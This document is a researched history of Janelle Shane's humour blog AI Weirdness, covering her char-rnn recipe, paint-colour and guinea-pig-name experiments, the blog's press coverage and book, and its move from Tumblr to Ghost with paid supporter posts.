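# AI Weirdness: a history of Janelle Shane's blog

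## How did a laser scientist's Tumblr become a blog about neural networks?

AI Weirdness is a humour and popular-science blog by Janelle Shane, an optics research scientist in Colorado. It began in 2013 as a Tumblr about life in a laser laboratory. Since 2016, most posts have shown what happens when Shane gives a neural network an everyday task, such as inventing recipes, paint colours or pickup lines. A neural network is a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its output imitates a set of examples, and the jokes come mostly from the ways the imitation fails.

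Shane is a laser scientist by profession and works with neural networks as a hobby. She earned a degree in electrical engineering at Michigan State University in 2007 and a master's in physics at the University of St Andrews. She completed her doctorate in electrical engineering in Shaya Fainman's research group at the University of California, San Diego, according to the university's news release *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017). She then joined Boulder Nonlinear Systems, where she makes computer-controlled holograms for studying the brain and devices that steer light, according to PCMag's *AI Makes The World A Weirder Place And That's Okay*.

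Shane's interest in odd machine behaviour predates the blog. In a 2020 interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, she traced it to a lecture she heard in 2002, when she was leaving high school for Michigan State. The speaker, Professor Eric Goodman, worked on genetic algorithms, programs that score a population of candidate designs, discard the poor ones, and breed new candidates by recombining and altering the good ones. One had evolved a car bumper that was supposed to crumple well in a crash. The bumper looked organic, unlike anything a human would have drawn, and it worked, though the engineers were not sure how. In another case, chemists wanted to find the arrangement of atoms that would give a molecule its lowest energy. The program had no rule against two atoms occupying the same place, so it put all of them at a single point, which rated as an excellent answer under the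 chemists' scoring.

Shane was recalling the talk eighteen years later, so she may have some details wrong. But it led her, as an undergraduate, to join a group that worked on genetic algorithms. She then worked with the chemist Marcos Dantus to apply them to lasers that fire femtosecond pulses, and her research stayed in optics after that.

### Lewis and Quark

Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous* dates Shane's blogging about neural networks to 2016, while UC San Diego dates the Tumblr to her years in graduate school. Both are right, because the Tumblr ran for almost three years before a neural network appeared on it.

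The earliest dated post found on AI Weirdness (2013) is from 30 April 2013. The archive runs from newest to oldest, and one undated post sits below it. A week later, the university's Jacobs School of Engineering announced a "new blog" by one of its graduate students in *Postcards from the FRONTIERS OF SCIENCE* (2013), which used the undated post's text as the caption to the first image. Shane therefore probably started the blog in the last days of April 2013, or not long before. The notice calls the blog "Postcards from the Frontiers of Science", and its banner portrayed the graduate student as a hardy explorer. The name Lewis and Quark, evidently a pun on the American explorers Lewis and Clark, comes from the Tumblr's address, lewisandquark.tumblr.com.

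That first post describes a mistake that left a desert of monoliths and canyons, all less than a hundredth as high as a human hair is wide. Shane had masked off a thin wall of semiconductor, meant to guide infrared light along a chip, so that an etching machine would cut away everything else. Mounting oil crept over the sample and shielded patches of it, which survived as towers. Shane ends the post by resolving to use less oil. In the post of 30 April, Shane calls a stray pillar one micrometre high a "nanopillarguy" and calculates that, at a human pace for its size, it would walk 5 millimetres an hour and reach the far end of the wall in about an hour. The recipe posts three years later have much the same structure. They display a failure for its looks and explain what went wrong.

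Other posts from that first spring showed a cup of green tea through a thermal camera and a funnel coated in cleanroom gold. In August 2014 Shane drew googly eyes on pictures of her half-finished nanolasers, explaining, "Because grad students." The University of California's research Tumblr picked up the picture, and Shane reposted its version in September 2015. The posts from the summer of 2015 were typical of the blog's laboratory years. They showed simulated laser light in rainbow colours, a petri dish of yeast painted for the Fourth of July, and the Gothic-looking scaffolding that the lab's 3D printer builds beneath overhanging parts. Another post was about the free snacks that optics suppliers pack into their shipments. Shane joked that researchers were immune to such inducements, though a second supplier had now started sending snacks too.

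The last of these posts, on 13 November 2015, was an extreme close-up of a human hair. The next post in the AI Weirdness archive is about a neural network.

### A list of impossible recipes

The software behind the change was then less than a year old. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) showed that a fairly simple network could learn to imitate a text passably, one character at a time. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, released his code with the essay on 21 May 2015. The program became known as char-rnn, and the essay went viral, according to *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'* (Thomas, 2025). Hobbyists and artists who had never built a network could now train one on any text file.

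Some of them still lacked the hardware. Ross Goodwin (2016), a New York University student generating text for his thesis, had no affordable access to graphics processors. He kept using older methods such as Markov chains, which choose each character based on what usually follows the last few, until the university let him use its computing cluster that December.

Tom Brewe, who posts code under the name nylki, published recipes generated by a char-rnn in *do androids dream of cooking?* The network had learned from about 35 megabytes of real recipes. The list was circulating by 12 June 2015, only three weeks after Karpathy's essay, when a user linked to it in MetaFilter's *YOWL THE COOKIE* (2015). A commenter there picked out a recipe that begins by preheating the oven and ends by serving a bowl of cold ingredients.

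Shane came across a list that called for "shredded bourbon" and "chopped water", and according to Scientific American it intrigued her enough to try the same thing on her own laptop. The magazine does not name the list's creator, but Shane's first recipe post credits Brewe's recipes as the inspiration. AI Weirdness' *The neural network doesn’t understand ingredients*, from 2 March 2016, traces the shredded bourbon to the network that inspired hers.

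### The Silicon Gourmet

Shane published that first post, *The Silicon Gourmet*, on 29 February 2016. "I'm not a neural network researcher," she wrote, adding that there had never been a better time to experiment, because the tools were free. She ran char-rnn on a 2010 MacBook Pro and trained it on recipes from a collection by David Shields. In her March posts, she gave the dataset's size as 30 megabytes, or about 30,000 recipes. These recipes were the network's only training data, and Shane told her readers that it began without even the knowledge of what English words are.

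The post prints samples from four stages of training, latest first. The earliest, from after a few tens of passes, is a jumble of letters, though lower-case letters already predominate and line breaks come about as often as they should. The second has recognisable quantities and fragments of food words, but its ingredient lists run on for pages because the network has not yet learned how long they should be. The third stage produces whole recipes in the wrong order, with baking as the first instruction and the note of the recipe's source in the middle of the method. The most advanced sample, "Pears Or To Garnestmeam", has a title, ingredients, a method and a yield in the right places, but its instructions still include nonsense such as "Discard head and turn into a nonstick spice."

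For the next few weeks Shane looked for particular kinds of failure in the network's output. One post covered its attempts to spell "teaspoon". A later digest, MetaFilter's *Completely Meat Chocolate Pie* (2017), collected several, including "ceaspoong", "tearpoon" and "tertlespoon". Another post covered pepper, which is difficult because the word means both a spice that cooks grind and a vegetable that they chop. Her favourite ingredients included "1 cup shelled whipping cream", "1 rosemary, peeled" and "½ cup unbleached diced cold water". AI Weirdness' *The neural network invents fancy new ingredients* listed some that an expensive grocer might stock, such as "canned pomegranate crescents".

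Shane chose the funniest lines from a great deal of output, so the posts show what the network could produce but give little indication of how often. She has been open about this. In a Recursor.TV interview, *Janelle Shane and the Art of Neural Network Science*, she described the experiments as closer to art and literature than to science. She said she was not testing anything systematically or trying to improve the algorithms; she wanted interesting mistakes. She seldom cooked the recipes. A 2018 O'Reilly conference biography records a single attempt, a batch of horseradish brownies, which it does not recommend.

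### How char-rnn writes

Char-rnn learns only to estimate the next character in a text, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. It has no dictionary or rules of grammar.

1. The program reads the training text one character at a time. Letters, digits, spaces and line breaks all count as characters.
2. After each character it updates its "hidden state", a list of numbers that serves as a running summary of what it has read. This loop, in which the old state helps to make the new one, is what makes the network "recurrent".
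3. From the hidden state it computes a score for every character that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. During training it compares those probabilities with the character that really does come next, and adjusts its internal numbers so that this character would have received a higher probability. As Shane put it to Big Think, the network is "constantly making guesses, checking its guesses" and refining its connections.
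5. To write, it draws one character at random according to the probabilities, takes that character as its next input, and repeats from step 2.

Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct next character. A university course chapter, *Character-Level Language Modeling*, points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 have the same training objective but differ in scale. Its example network chooses among about 65 characters and has thousands of adjustable numbers, while the GPT models choose among some 50,000 word fragments and have billions.

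Step 5 includes a setting called temperature, which controls how often the program picks less likely characters. If character *i* has the score sᵢ and the temperature is T, then its probability is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the possible characters. Suppose the network has just written "1 cup chopped wa". The next letter might be *l*, on the way to "walnuts", or *t* for "water", or *f* for "wafers". Give these the scores 2, 1 and 0 and ignore every other letter. The scores are illustrative and do not come from Shane's network.

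| Next letter | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l (walnuts) | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| t (water) | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| f (wafers) | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

(The columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.) Chopped water turns up about one time in eight at the low temperature and nearly one time in three at the high temperature.

A low temperature distorts what the network has learned. Stanford NLP's *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* gives the example of a person who, when asked what day it is, says "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time and names each of the seven days 10 per cent of the time. A perfect model of this person, sampled at temperature 1, reproduces those proportions. At 0.5, "I don't know" rises to 56 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero, so does the chance that the model names a day. A humorist needs a temperature high enough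 to produce something novel instead of the same few stock phrases, but low enough to keep the spelling correct and avoid gibberish.

### Why the recipes lose their thread

Shane's network worked with 65 characters at a time, roughly a line of print. She compared this to the memory of a goldfish. By the time a recipe's instructions begin, its title is outside the window. The hidden state can in principle carry information from earlier text, but in char-rnn the length of the window also limits how far back training can trace the cause of a wrong guess. Training therefore constantly reinforces patterns that fit inside the window, such as spelling, "preheat oven to" or a number followed by a unit, but provides almost no reinforcement for a link between the title and the last step of the method.

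"Pears Or To Garnestmeam" shows this. Its ingredient list has no pears and no salmon, yet the first step of the method is to brown salmon in oil. The list ends with 2 eggs, but 4 are poured out later in the method. About 130 characters separate the two numbers, twice the length of the window. Individual lines are far more convincing, because what should follow "Chill in" depends mostly on the words just before it.

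Sampling makes matters worse because the program never revises. Each character it draws influences the next, so one unlucky letter can lead to a word that no recipe contains. At a made-up error rate of one character in a hundred, a 600-character recipe would have six errors on average, and about one recipe in 400 would have none.

A longer memory would not have fixed every error. When Shane returned to recipes in 2018 with a newer program, AI Weirdness (2018) blamed the early failures on a memory "only a few words long" and on the lack of any concept that the letters stood for ingredients that things were happening to. Brewe's chopped water is the second kind of error, because the whole phrase fits easily within 65 characters. The network had no information about water beyond the words that tend to surround it.

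### Training from scratch and prompting

Shane trained the network from scratch, with no prior knowledge, so everything the Silicon Gourmet produced came from one cookbook file. Someone who wants machine-written recipes today would more likely use a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of text, often from the internet. They would steer it with a prompt, a typed request that doesn't change the model's internal numbers. In *The Post-‘Weirdness’ Era of Machine-Generated Jokes*, Evalyn (2023) compared what Shane's char-rnn made of a small dataset with what ChatGPT wrote when asked for the same thing.

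Fine-tuning falls between the two and means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style*, the essayist Gwern first trained a character network from scratch on about 30 out-of-copyright books, and later fine-tuned GPT-2, a pretrained model from OpenAI, on a large collection of poetry.

### Beyond the cookbook

Char-rnn can also continue a text that somebody else has begun. Shane soon used this for "Cooking with Cthulhu", in which she trained a network on the complete works of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft and gave it unfinished recipes to complete. One result advised the cook to test the corners of a dish, "as center will seem like the next horror". Later, in "Cthulhu in the Kitchen", she did the reverse and gave phrases from Lovecraft to the network trained on recipes. UC San Diego's account calls the results mashups, though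 each network had learned from only one kind of text. The comedy comes from continuing an opening in one style with vocabulary from the other. The line that the university chose as most representative begins as horror and ends with "what manner of fear lurked on a cookie cutter".

A list of superheroes may have mattered more for the blog's future. Shane took the list from a fan website in March 2016 and expected it to be far too small for a network to learn from, but the network still produced "Sapgirl". If a few hundred names were enough, almost any list could become a post, and Shane already had the laptop and the software. She moved on to Pokémon that summer.

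Shane did not announce a change of subject. In the middle of the March recipes, she reposted a University of California item that featured her as the expert on whether lasers could speed up the internet. But optics was no longer a main subject of the blog, and would not be again until 2026. The archive now has 102 posts under "char-rnn" and 8 under "microscopy art".

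## How did the blog find its readers?

Shane's early lists sometimes turned up in places she had not sent them. Meyer (2017) reported in The Atlantic that members of a death-metal forum had found band names invented by her network, including Inbumblious and Vomberdean, and had started arguing about genres. Meyer was interviewing Shane because of a post about house paint that she published in mid-May 2017 and that went viral within days.

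### Stanky Bean and Burf Pink

Every slightly different beige in a paint shop has its own name, and people invent those names for a living. In *New paint colors invented by neural network*, a post on AI Weirdness, Shane asked whether AI could help name paints before the good names ran out. She gave char-rnn a list of about 7,700 colours from Sherwin-Williams, an American paint company. Each entry had a name and RGB values, three whole numbers from 0 to 255 that set how much red, green and blue light a screen mixes to make the colour. The network therefore had to invent both a colour and a name that matched it.

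Shane checked the network's progress at several points during training, using a low temperature to see what it had learned for certain. At the first checkpoint, the numbers were already valid colours, but the names were blends such as "Caae Brae" and "Saae Ble". By the second, the network could spell "green" and "gray" but attached them to the wrong colours. Near the end of training, it matched some basic colours to their names. Hurky White was white and Navel Tan was tan. It still made plenty of mistakes, such as a mustard yellow "Ice Gray" and a brown "Ferry Purple".

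Shane told Meyer that the mismatches probably came from the network processing numbers one digit at a time. It handles 216 as the characters 2, 1 and 6 rather than as a quantity. Red values of 199 and 200 look the same on a screen but share no digits. Values of 100 and 200 differ by only one digit, although 100 is a much darker red.

People mostly passed around the rude or queasy names, such as Stanky Bean, Turdly, Rose Hork, Burf Pink and Sindis Poop. Shane's own favourites were Hurky White and Caring Tan. In Gizmodo's *The First AI-Generated Paint Names Include ‘Homestar Brown’ and ‘Stanky Bean’*, she said it was tempting to correct a name that was almost a word, but that this took the fun out of it. She published the names exactly as the computer generated them.

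By 19 May, Ars Technica had published an article about the colours, and David Singer, who managed software standards at Apple, had sent the link to a mailing list about CSS, the language that sets the colours and layout of web pages. Singer (2017) asked for Dorkwood and Stanky Bean to be added to CSS's list of named colours. *The unreasonable hilarity of recurrent neural networks* (2017), on the linguistics blog Language Log, directed readers to Karpathy's essay first and then to Shane's post. Piepenbring's *The Robots Are Color-Blind, and Other News* (2017), in The Paris Review, joked that robots despise humans for finding beauty in colour. IFLScience's *An AI Was Trained To Create New Colors* concluded that people in the creative arts were safe from the robot uprising.

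In a follow-up on AI Weirdness, Shane put part of the blame on her own settings, joking that the network had been trying to improve all along and that she "kept screwing it up". She had set the temperature "pretty high" for the first post. When she turned it down slightly, the names matched their colours better, and the output drifted gradually from greens through browns to blues and yellows, as the original list must have done.

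Many readers also suggested that RGB was the problem, because it corresponds poorly to how people see colour, so Shane tried two other systems. One describes a colour by hue, saturation and brightness, and the other by lightness and two scales that run from green to red and from blue to yellow. Neither made much difference. One reader compiled a larger dataset, adding colours from other paint companies and from a survey by the webcomic xkcd. With that list, nearly every name the network produced was a plausible match for its colour. Shane credited the improvement to "more data", but the reader had also put every name into lower case, so the network no longer had to learn two versions of each letter. Her test could not separate the effects of the two changes.

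The follow-up appeared in the same week as the original viral post, according to Hyperallergic's *From Farty Red to Le Cute White*. The American Mathematical Society's *Best of the Bots* (2017) recommended the follow-up over the original, but noted that "copper panty" was only a marginal improvement.

### You look like a thing

According to UC San Diego's news release, the blog first drew attention with its paint colours, but Engadget's *This neural network generates weird and adorable pickup lines* (2017) came out five weeks before the paint colours did. Shane had nearly abandoned the pickup-line experiment. In *Can AI learn to flirt?* (2019), she recalls that the lines she gathered from the internet were all awful, and that a network trained on them could have produced thousands more. She went ahead because collecting them had already taken an inconvenient amount of time and she had a blog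 post to write.

The output was mostly innocent. It included "You must be a tringle? Cause you're the only thing here" and "You look like a thing and I love you". Smithsonian magazine's *This Artificial Neural Network Generates Absurd Pickup Lines* reported that Shane told her readers the worst lines in the dataset relied on wordplay that the network could not reproduce. The network learned to reliably use only words that appeared many times, such as "heart", "love" and "beautiful". If the same insults had recurred throughout the list, it would probably have learned those instead.

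According to a September 2017 UC San Diego release, which gives no broadcast date, the pick-up lines became a question on NPR's comedy news quiz "Wait Wait... Don't Tell Me!". The programme returned to the subject on 27 March 2021, after Shane repeated the experiment with versions of GPT-3, a large pretrained model from OpenAI. In NPR's *Panel Questions* (2021), the host asked what artificial intelligence had not become much better at inventing, and the announcer offered a line about "two rainbows and a rainbow of eyes" as a hint. Panellist Helen Hong said the lines were better than half of the messages she received through online dating. Three days later, Dazed covered the same experiment in *These artificial intelligence-generated pick-up lines are incredibly not hot* (Dawson, 2021).

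### The guinea pigs

In June 2017, the Portland Guinea Pig Rescue in Oregon emailed Shane to ask whether she had ever trained a neural network to generate guinea pig names. The rescue often took in many unnamed animals at once from hoarding cases. Its staff sent her the names of every guinea pig they had ever rescued, their own pets, and any others they could find online. Shane had results the same day. AI Weirdness' *Neural networks can name guinea pigs* (2017) lists Fuzzable, Hanger Dan and Spockers among the successes, and Fleshy and "Bho8otteeddeeceul" among the failures. The rescue also used names from her earlier experiments, calling one animal Stargoon, after a paint colour, and threatening to name a rowdy one Stoomy Brown.

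A second shelter, the Morris Animal Refuge in Philadelphia, soon wrote to Shane with nine guinea pigs to name. Its outreach coordinator had seen a Twitter thread about the Portland animals, according to Technical.ly's *A neural network named these 9 guinea pigs*. The guinea pigs' new names included Hally Flope, Astrono and Biinshecklesseon.

UC San Diego's release merges the two organisations into a "Morris Animal Refuge in Portland, Ore." and attributes the names Princess Pow, Popchop and Fuzzable to it. Shane's second post, *More neural network guinea pig names* (2017), shows that those three names went to the Portland rescue and that the Morris refuge is in Philadelphia.

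The second post also reused old data. Shane interleaved the guinea pig names line by line with superhero names and with the names of metal bands that began with "Dark", "Death" or "Evil". The network learned to alternate and mostly did so, but it sometimes mixed the genres and produced names such as Dark Piggy and Deathmop.

The Next Web (2017) covered the use of a neural network to name rescue guinea pigs and raised the question of whether this was the best use of neural networks ever. Other coverage included IFLScience's *Rescue Center Uses AI To Name Their Guinea Pigs* (2017), Gizmodo's *This is What Happens When You Teach an AI* and Smithsonian magazine's *Neural Network Generates Adorable Names for Rescue Guinea Pigs*. The stories that can be dated appeared close together.

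| Date in 2017 | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Engadget | Pickup lines |
| By 19 May | Ars Technica | Paint colours |
| By 21 May | Language Log | Paint colours |
| 25 May | The Paris Review, by Piepenbring | Paint colours |
| By 29 May | The Atlantic, by Meyer; The A.V. Club | Paint colours |
| 29 May | American Mathematical Society | Paint colours, both posts |
| 16 June | The Next Web | Guinea pigs |
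| 20 June | IFLScience | Guinea pigs |
| 15 September | UC San Diego | Profile of Shane |

### Readers with lists

Because Shane trained char-rnn from scratch, every new subject needed a new list, and at first she had to find or assemble it herself. In 2017 she told UC San Diego that media attention was helping her get datasets that had previously been harder to obtain. Lafeber, a pet-food company, mentioned in its article about the guinea pigs that she also asked for suggestions.

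The Portland request shows how this worked. The rescue's director and one of its volunteers were already reading Lewis and Quark to cheer themselves up during a difficult period, according to Comic Sands' *A Computer Is Picking Names Like "Spockers" for Rescued Guinea Pigs*. They supplied a list Shane did not have, and the resulting post drew press and Twitter attention, which brought in the Philadelphia refuge. Later, the AFK Cat Rescue of Huntsville, Alabama, asked for kitten names, which led to another post on AI Weirdness.

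The process went on for longer with Dungeons & Dragons, a game in which players act out adventures with their own characters, following rulebooks full of spells and monsters. Shane first trained a network on a small set of spells, and then on another dataset. By the time she reached character biographies, she was thanking "the wonderful readers of this blog" for making it possible to use Dungeons & Dragons data "of all sorts". Biographies are a good example of what an audience can offer, because players write them for their own games and no company publishes a catalogue.

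By November 2019, the radio programme Science Friday had sent Shane a couple of hundred of its past topics and asked for new ones, ahead of an interview with her. She thought the list was too short to train a network from scratch, because the network would mostly have copied it, so she gave it to a pretrained model from OpenAI to continue. In Science Friday's *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), the host reads out the results, which included "spider buster" and "vaporize shoes".

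Nobody appears to have published reliable readership figures for the blog over time, so its growth is impossible to measure. The 2017 articles call the paint post viral without giving visit numbers. Readers had contributed more than 7,100 Halloween costumes by 2019, according to AI Weirdness, but one person could have sent dozens, so the total doesn't show how many readers took part.

By then other writers were also turning to Shane for explanations. In June 2018, the comedian Keaton Patti posted a mock script and claimed that a bot had written it after watching 1,000 hours of Olive Garden restaurant commercials. Many similar jokes circulated. The American Mathematical Society's *Return of the Bots* (2018) set out to debunk them and credited Shane with explaining how they differed from text that a network had really generated.

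### TED and the book

At the TED conference in April 2019, Shane argued that the danger of AI was that it would do exactly what people asked, not that it would rebel. In one of her examples, a program has to assemble robot parts into something that can travel from one point to another. It builds a tower, which falls over and lands at the destination. That solution satisfies the instructions, so the fault lies in how the programmer described the task. The argument resembles the genetic-algorithm stories that Shane heard before university.

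Her book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, took two years to write and came out that November from Voracious, an imprint of Hachette. The title is the pickup line from 2017. Shane wrote that the network, with a virtual brain about as complex as a worm's, had missed the crudeness of its examples and found "a different, arguably better, solution to the problem of making a stranger smile". The book uses such experiments to explain how machine learning works and where it fails. Science Friday's introduction to the interview gave two typical cases. A network that seems to recognise sheep may have learned only what a grassy hill looks like, and one that seems to spot skin tumours may be detecting the ruler that doctors place beside them in photographs.

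The book received warm reviews. The Christian Science Monitor called it "eye-opening" and found its scepticism about AI replacing human workers reassuring, while Publishers Weekly described it as an accessible primer. The Verge included it in a list of the best new science fiction, though it noted that the book was science fact. Fast Company named Shane one of its 100 most creative people in business, according to Hachette Book Group's *Janelle Shane*.

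Parts of the book's 2019 outlook are now dated. Shane told Science Friday that even the most sophisticated text generators lost coherence as they went on, which was true then. She also said that AI smarter than people would probably not arrive in our lifetimes, a forecast that now looks much less likely to be right.

### Paint again, at the Smithsonian

In January 2022, Shane was Futurist in Residence at the Smithsonian's Arts and Industries Building in Washington, and she used the residency to return to paint colours. AI Weirdness' *New AI paint colors* (2022) explains that GPT-3's training data had included the popular paint websites. When she gave it real colour names and asked for more, it produced existing names or slight variations on them. She had to prompt it with the garbled names from 2017 to get entertaining results.

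The largest version of GPT-3 then produced colours such as Hog Wash, with usable RGB values. Ada, the smallest, often got the format wrong. Its "Painted Batman" had a red value of 2179, about eight and a half times the maximum, and "Starbat" had four coordinates instead of three. The much simpler char-rnn had produced valid RGB values by its first checkpoint. It had trained on thousands of entries in that format and nothing else, whereas Ada had only a few examples in its prompt. Visitors could take the new colours home on souvenir tags until the middle of February.

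Descriptions of Shane changed as her audience grew. In 2017 Meyer wrote in The Atlantic that she was not a professional artificial-intelligence researcher, but by 2021 NPR was introducing her as "an AI researcher". On 3 September 2026 she and the career consultant Alaina G. Levine were guests on the weekly podcast of the magazine Physics World, in the episode *‘Unicorn careers’ in STEM and the weirdness of AI* (Harris, 2026). The magazine called Shane an "optics and artificial-intelligence researcher".

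## Where has the blog been published, and who pays for it?

AI Weirdness was on Tumblr until about mid-2021. Since then it has had its own site, which runs on Ghost, an open-source program for publishing blogs and newsletters. During the Tumblr years, Shane also emailed posts to subscribers through Substack, a newsletter service that lets writers charge for some issues. The main posts are free to read, and paying readers, whom Shane calls supporters, get extra posts.

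### From Lewis and Quark to aiweirdness.com

Shane does not seem to have written a history of these moves, but she often links to her earlier experiments, and the links usually keep the address the older post had at the time. Her recipe posts of March 2016 linked to lewisandquark.tumblr.com. By December 2019, AI Weirdness posts linked to aiweirdness.com instead, but the rest of the address still had Tumblr's format, the word "post" followed by a long number, so Shane had given the blog its own domain name while keeping it on Tumblr.

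The blog probably became AI Weirdness after June 2017, when the staff of the Portland guinea pig rescue were still reading it as Lewis and Quark. No evidence narrows the date further. The blog kept using Tumblr addresses for at least a year after December 2019, as they appear in a Christmas 2020 post about machine-written carols.

The Substack newsletter's start date is also unclear. Reletter's *AI Weirdness*, an entry in a commercial newsletter directory, describes a mix of free and paid issues and gives a total of 505, at a rate of two a week. At that rate, 505 issues would take almost five years, which would put the first in 2016, before Substack existed. Either one figure is wrong or Shane added older posts when she set up the newsletter. The directory's list of recent issues is more useful because the titles match posts on the blog.

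### The move to Ghost

The change of software took several months in 2021. Tumblr and Twitter encode the time of posting in each post's ID number, so an old link often gives the date of a post that has none.

| Date in 2021 | Evidence |
|---|---|
| March | The folder that holds the Ghost site's logo |
| 7 May or later | "Botsplaining", a post that answers a tweet of 7 May |
| About 21 May | "AI-generated food trucks", the next post, on both Tumblr and Substack |
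| After the food trucks | A Substack notice with the title "AI Weirdness has moved!" |
| About 2 July | "The art of asking nicely", still at a Tumblr address |
| Probably July | "Can I generate a gothic wardrobe?", with links in the present format |

Ghost files each image under the year and month of its upload. The logo on the present site is in the folder for March 2021, which suggests that Shane had started to set up Ghost by then. The site may have opened later, because an image can be uploaded months before it is first used. For example, the photographs in a post that Shane published in October 2026 are in the folder for April 2026.

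The newsletter seems to have moved before the website did. According to the directory Reletter, the last ordinary Substack issues were the food-truck post and a paid companion to it, followed by a notice of the move. The blog's next post after the food trucks, about contestants on the dating show *The Bachelorette*, is not listed among the Substack issues. If Reletter's list is complete, Shane had stopped using Substack by the time she wrote that post, probably in late May or June.

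Links in two posts from that summer suggest that the blog moved from Tumblr to its present website in July. In a post about generating pictures from "an internet grab bag", Shane linked to "The art of asking nicely" at its Tumblr address. Two posts later, in the post about the gothic wardrobe, Shane linked to the same article at its present address, which includes the title in words and no number. The next post cites a tweet of 22 July. Shane could have corrected a link afterwards, though.

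Her reason for leaving is unknown. The directory publicly shows only the notice's title and its greeting, "Hi everyone!", and no later post explaining the decision has been found. Moving to Ghost put the public posts, the mailing list and the payments in one place, but that may not have been her motive.

The site's images are on Ghost's storage, so Shane probably rents space from Ghost rather than running its free software on her own server. Ghost's *AI Weirdness*, an entry in the company's directory of publications, lists the blog under technology.

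### What supporters get

The food-truck post is an example of how the paid part works. A reader, Lindsay Diamond, had suggested that a neural network might help a new food truck find a gimmick. Shane wrote short descriptions of five real trucks, including Bananarchy and the Grillenium Falcon, and had GPT-3 continue the list. The model's four sizes, from largest to smallest, were DaVinci, Curie, Babbage and Ada.

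DaVinci and Curie both added real food trucks to the list, though DaVinci gave one a time-traveling van. Ada usually continued the list with food trucks too, but it had learned too little to name real ones. Shane liked Ada's suggestions best. They included Dumplings Rope, Dry Sprout Bakery Bakery, and a truck called They You that served "turbo treat and funnel cake".

All of that was free. At the end of the post, which is still on AI Weirdness, readers were offered the choice of becoming supporters to see Babbage's list or subscribing for free to get new posts by email. On Substack, the list went out as a paid issue, "Why are all of Babbage's food trucks so creepy". In the opening lines, which anyone could read, Shane warned that many of the ideas had turned into "horror show food trucks".

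Free readers therefore got the whole experiment, including its main finding that the largest model's output was too well informed to be funny, while paying supporters got extra jokes. These must have been easy for Shane to provide, because she had already run the prompt through the other models and her experiments always produced more text than she could fit in a post.

The arrangement continued after the move. At the end of *Jolly Rancher fluorescence* (2026), Shane linked to a bonus post in which one of her cats interrupts the photography, and told supporters that they were "extremely awesome for helping me pay my blog hosting bill". She added that they could also read about the cat in the alt text, the written description of an image for people who cannot see it. The bonus post for *Blacklight candy* (Shane, 2026) was closer to the food-truck model. The free post shows sweets under ultraviolet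 torches, and the one for supporters shows what happened when she used lasers.

Shane did not mention a price or levels of support in her posts from that autumn. The site's sign-up messages refer to "full access" after a checkout through Stripe, a card payment processor. She has not published the number of supporters, so readers cannot tell whether their payments cover all or only part of the hosting bill.

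### Other income

Shane does not have to live on income from the blog. She had a job in optics before it became popular, and in *Laser Light Cannon* (2026), a review of a cartoon weapon, she still wrote "as a laser scientist".

Shane also has a book, and the *Book* page on her personal website links to six booksellers. There she tells readers who want to support the blog to sign up for email updates, but the sign-up link still goes to Substack, which the newsletter left years ago. The website also has sections for her talks and other writing, and its footer links to her Bluesky, Instagram and Mastodon accounts.

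The most recent addition is a clothes shop. Shane wrote in *Laser merch photoshoot (sabotaged by cat)* (Shane, 2026) that she had long envied astronomers and biologists their themed clothing. She therefore designed hoodies with the word "LASERS" on them, shirts with a pattern of beams, and scarves with small lenses. A factory prints each item after a customer orders it, so she does not need to buy stock in advance. She asked readers to suggest other laser-related things they would like to wear. Three weeks later she linked to the shop from the post about sweets, and then confirmed in an update that the laser-beam shirt glows under ultraviolet light.

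None of these sources has a public figure attached, so there is no way to rank them.

### What the move did to the archive

Shane moved the old posts to the blog's present site, and at least some of the old addresses still work. For example, the Tumblr address of the food-truck post opens the copy there. This matters because many readers found the blog through links in news stories, most of which nobody will ever update.

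The import from Tumblr left other traces. In the blog's list of drawing prompts for October 2022, Shane linked to an earlier year's list whose address consists only of an 18-digit Tumblr number. The import probably had no title from which to make a more readable address. Some links inside the posts also still lead to Tumblr, including one in a 2016 recipe that goes to lewisandquark.tumblr.com.

Reposts caused a different problem, because Tumblr users can republish each other's posts without a title, and the present archive shows these as "(Untitled)". One is the University of California item about lasers and the internet that Shane reposted in March 2016. Another, from around the start of 2020, announces Shane's interview on the linguistics podcast Lingthusiasm and appears next to "Robo-Lingthusiasm", a post with almost the same text.

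The total on Shane's author page therefore overstates the number of distinct posts, though nobody seems to have counted the duplicates. It probably includes bonus posts too, since the site's "previous post" links include them alongside ordinary entries. The archive has more than 800 entries, but Shane may not have written that many articles.

### How often Shane posts

The totals are more reliable as a measure of pace, because an old duplicate adds the same amount to each total and doesn't affect the difference between them. Shane had 838 posts on the site in September 2025 and 850 by January 2026, an increase of twelve in about four months. Shane had added only two more by June, and those may have been a single article and its bonus. As of June, the newest post was a set of machine-written ideas for April Fools' Day.

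Only rough post counts are available for earlier years. ooh.directory's *AI Weirdness*, an entry in a catalogue of blogs, lists 23 posts for 2022, 44 for 2023 and 16 for 2024, but warns that errors in fetching the feed may have left gaps. It also lists a bonus post as a separate five-word entry, presumably the public stub of something longer. The 44 posts of 2023 therefore included fewer than 44 full articles, but they still suggest a much busier year than the one that ended in June 2026.

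Shane posted more often again that autumn, when she turned to lasers and fluorescence. *Do they even lase?* (Shane, 2026), published on 25 September, ranked cartoon gemstones by their promise as lasers. Further posts followed on 9, 16 and 30 October and 6 November, and *Fluorescent Thanksgiving* (Shane, 2026) came out on 20 November. She published at least six main posts and at least three bonus posts in those eight weeks, compared with two entries of any kind between January and June. All six main posts came out on a Friday.

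## How did the blog's subject change as AI changed?

Halloween costumes are the easiest way to compare the networks Shane has used, because she has returned to them so often. In 2017 she generated costumes with char-rnn. In 2019 she used GPT-2, and by then she had a list of more than 7,100 costumes from readers. In 2025 she went back to char-rnn. Around Halloween 2026 the blog had no costumes, and she wrote instead about sweets that glow under ultraviolet light.

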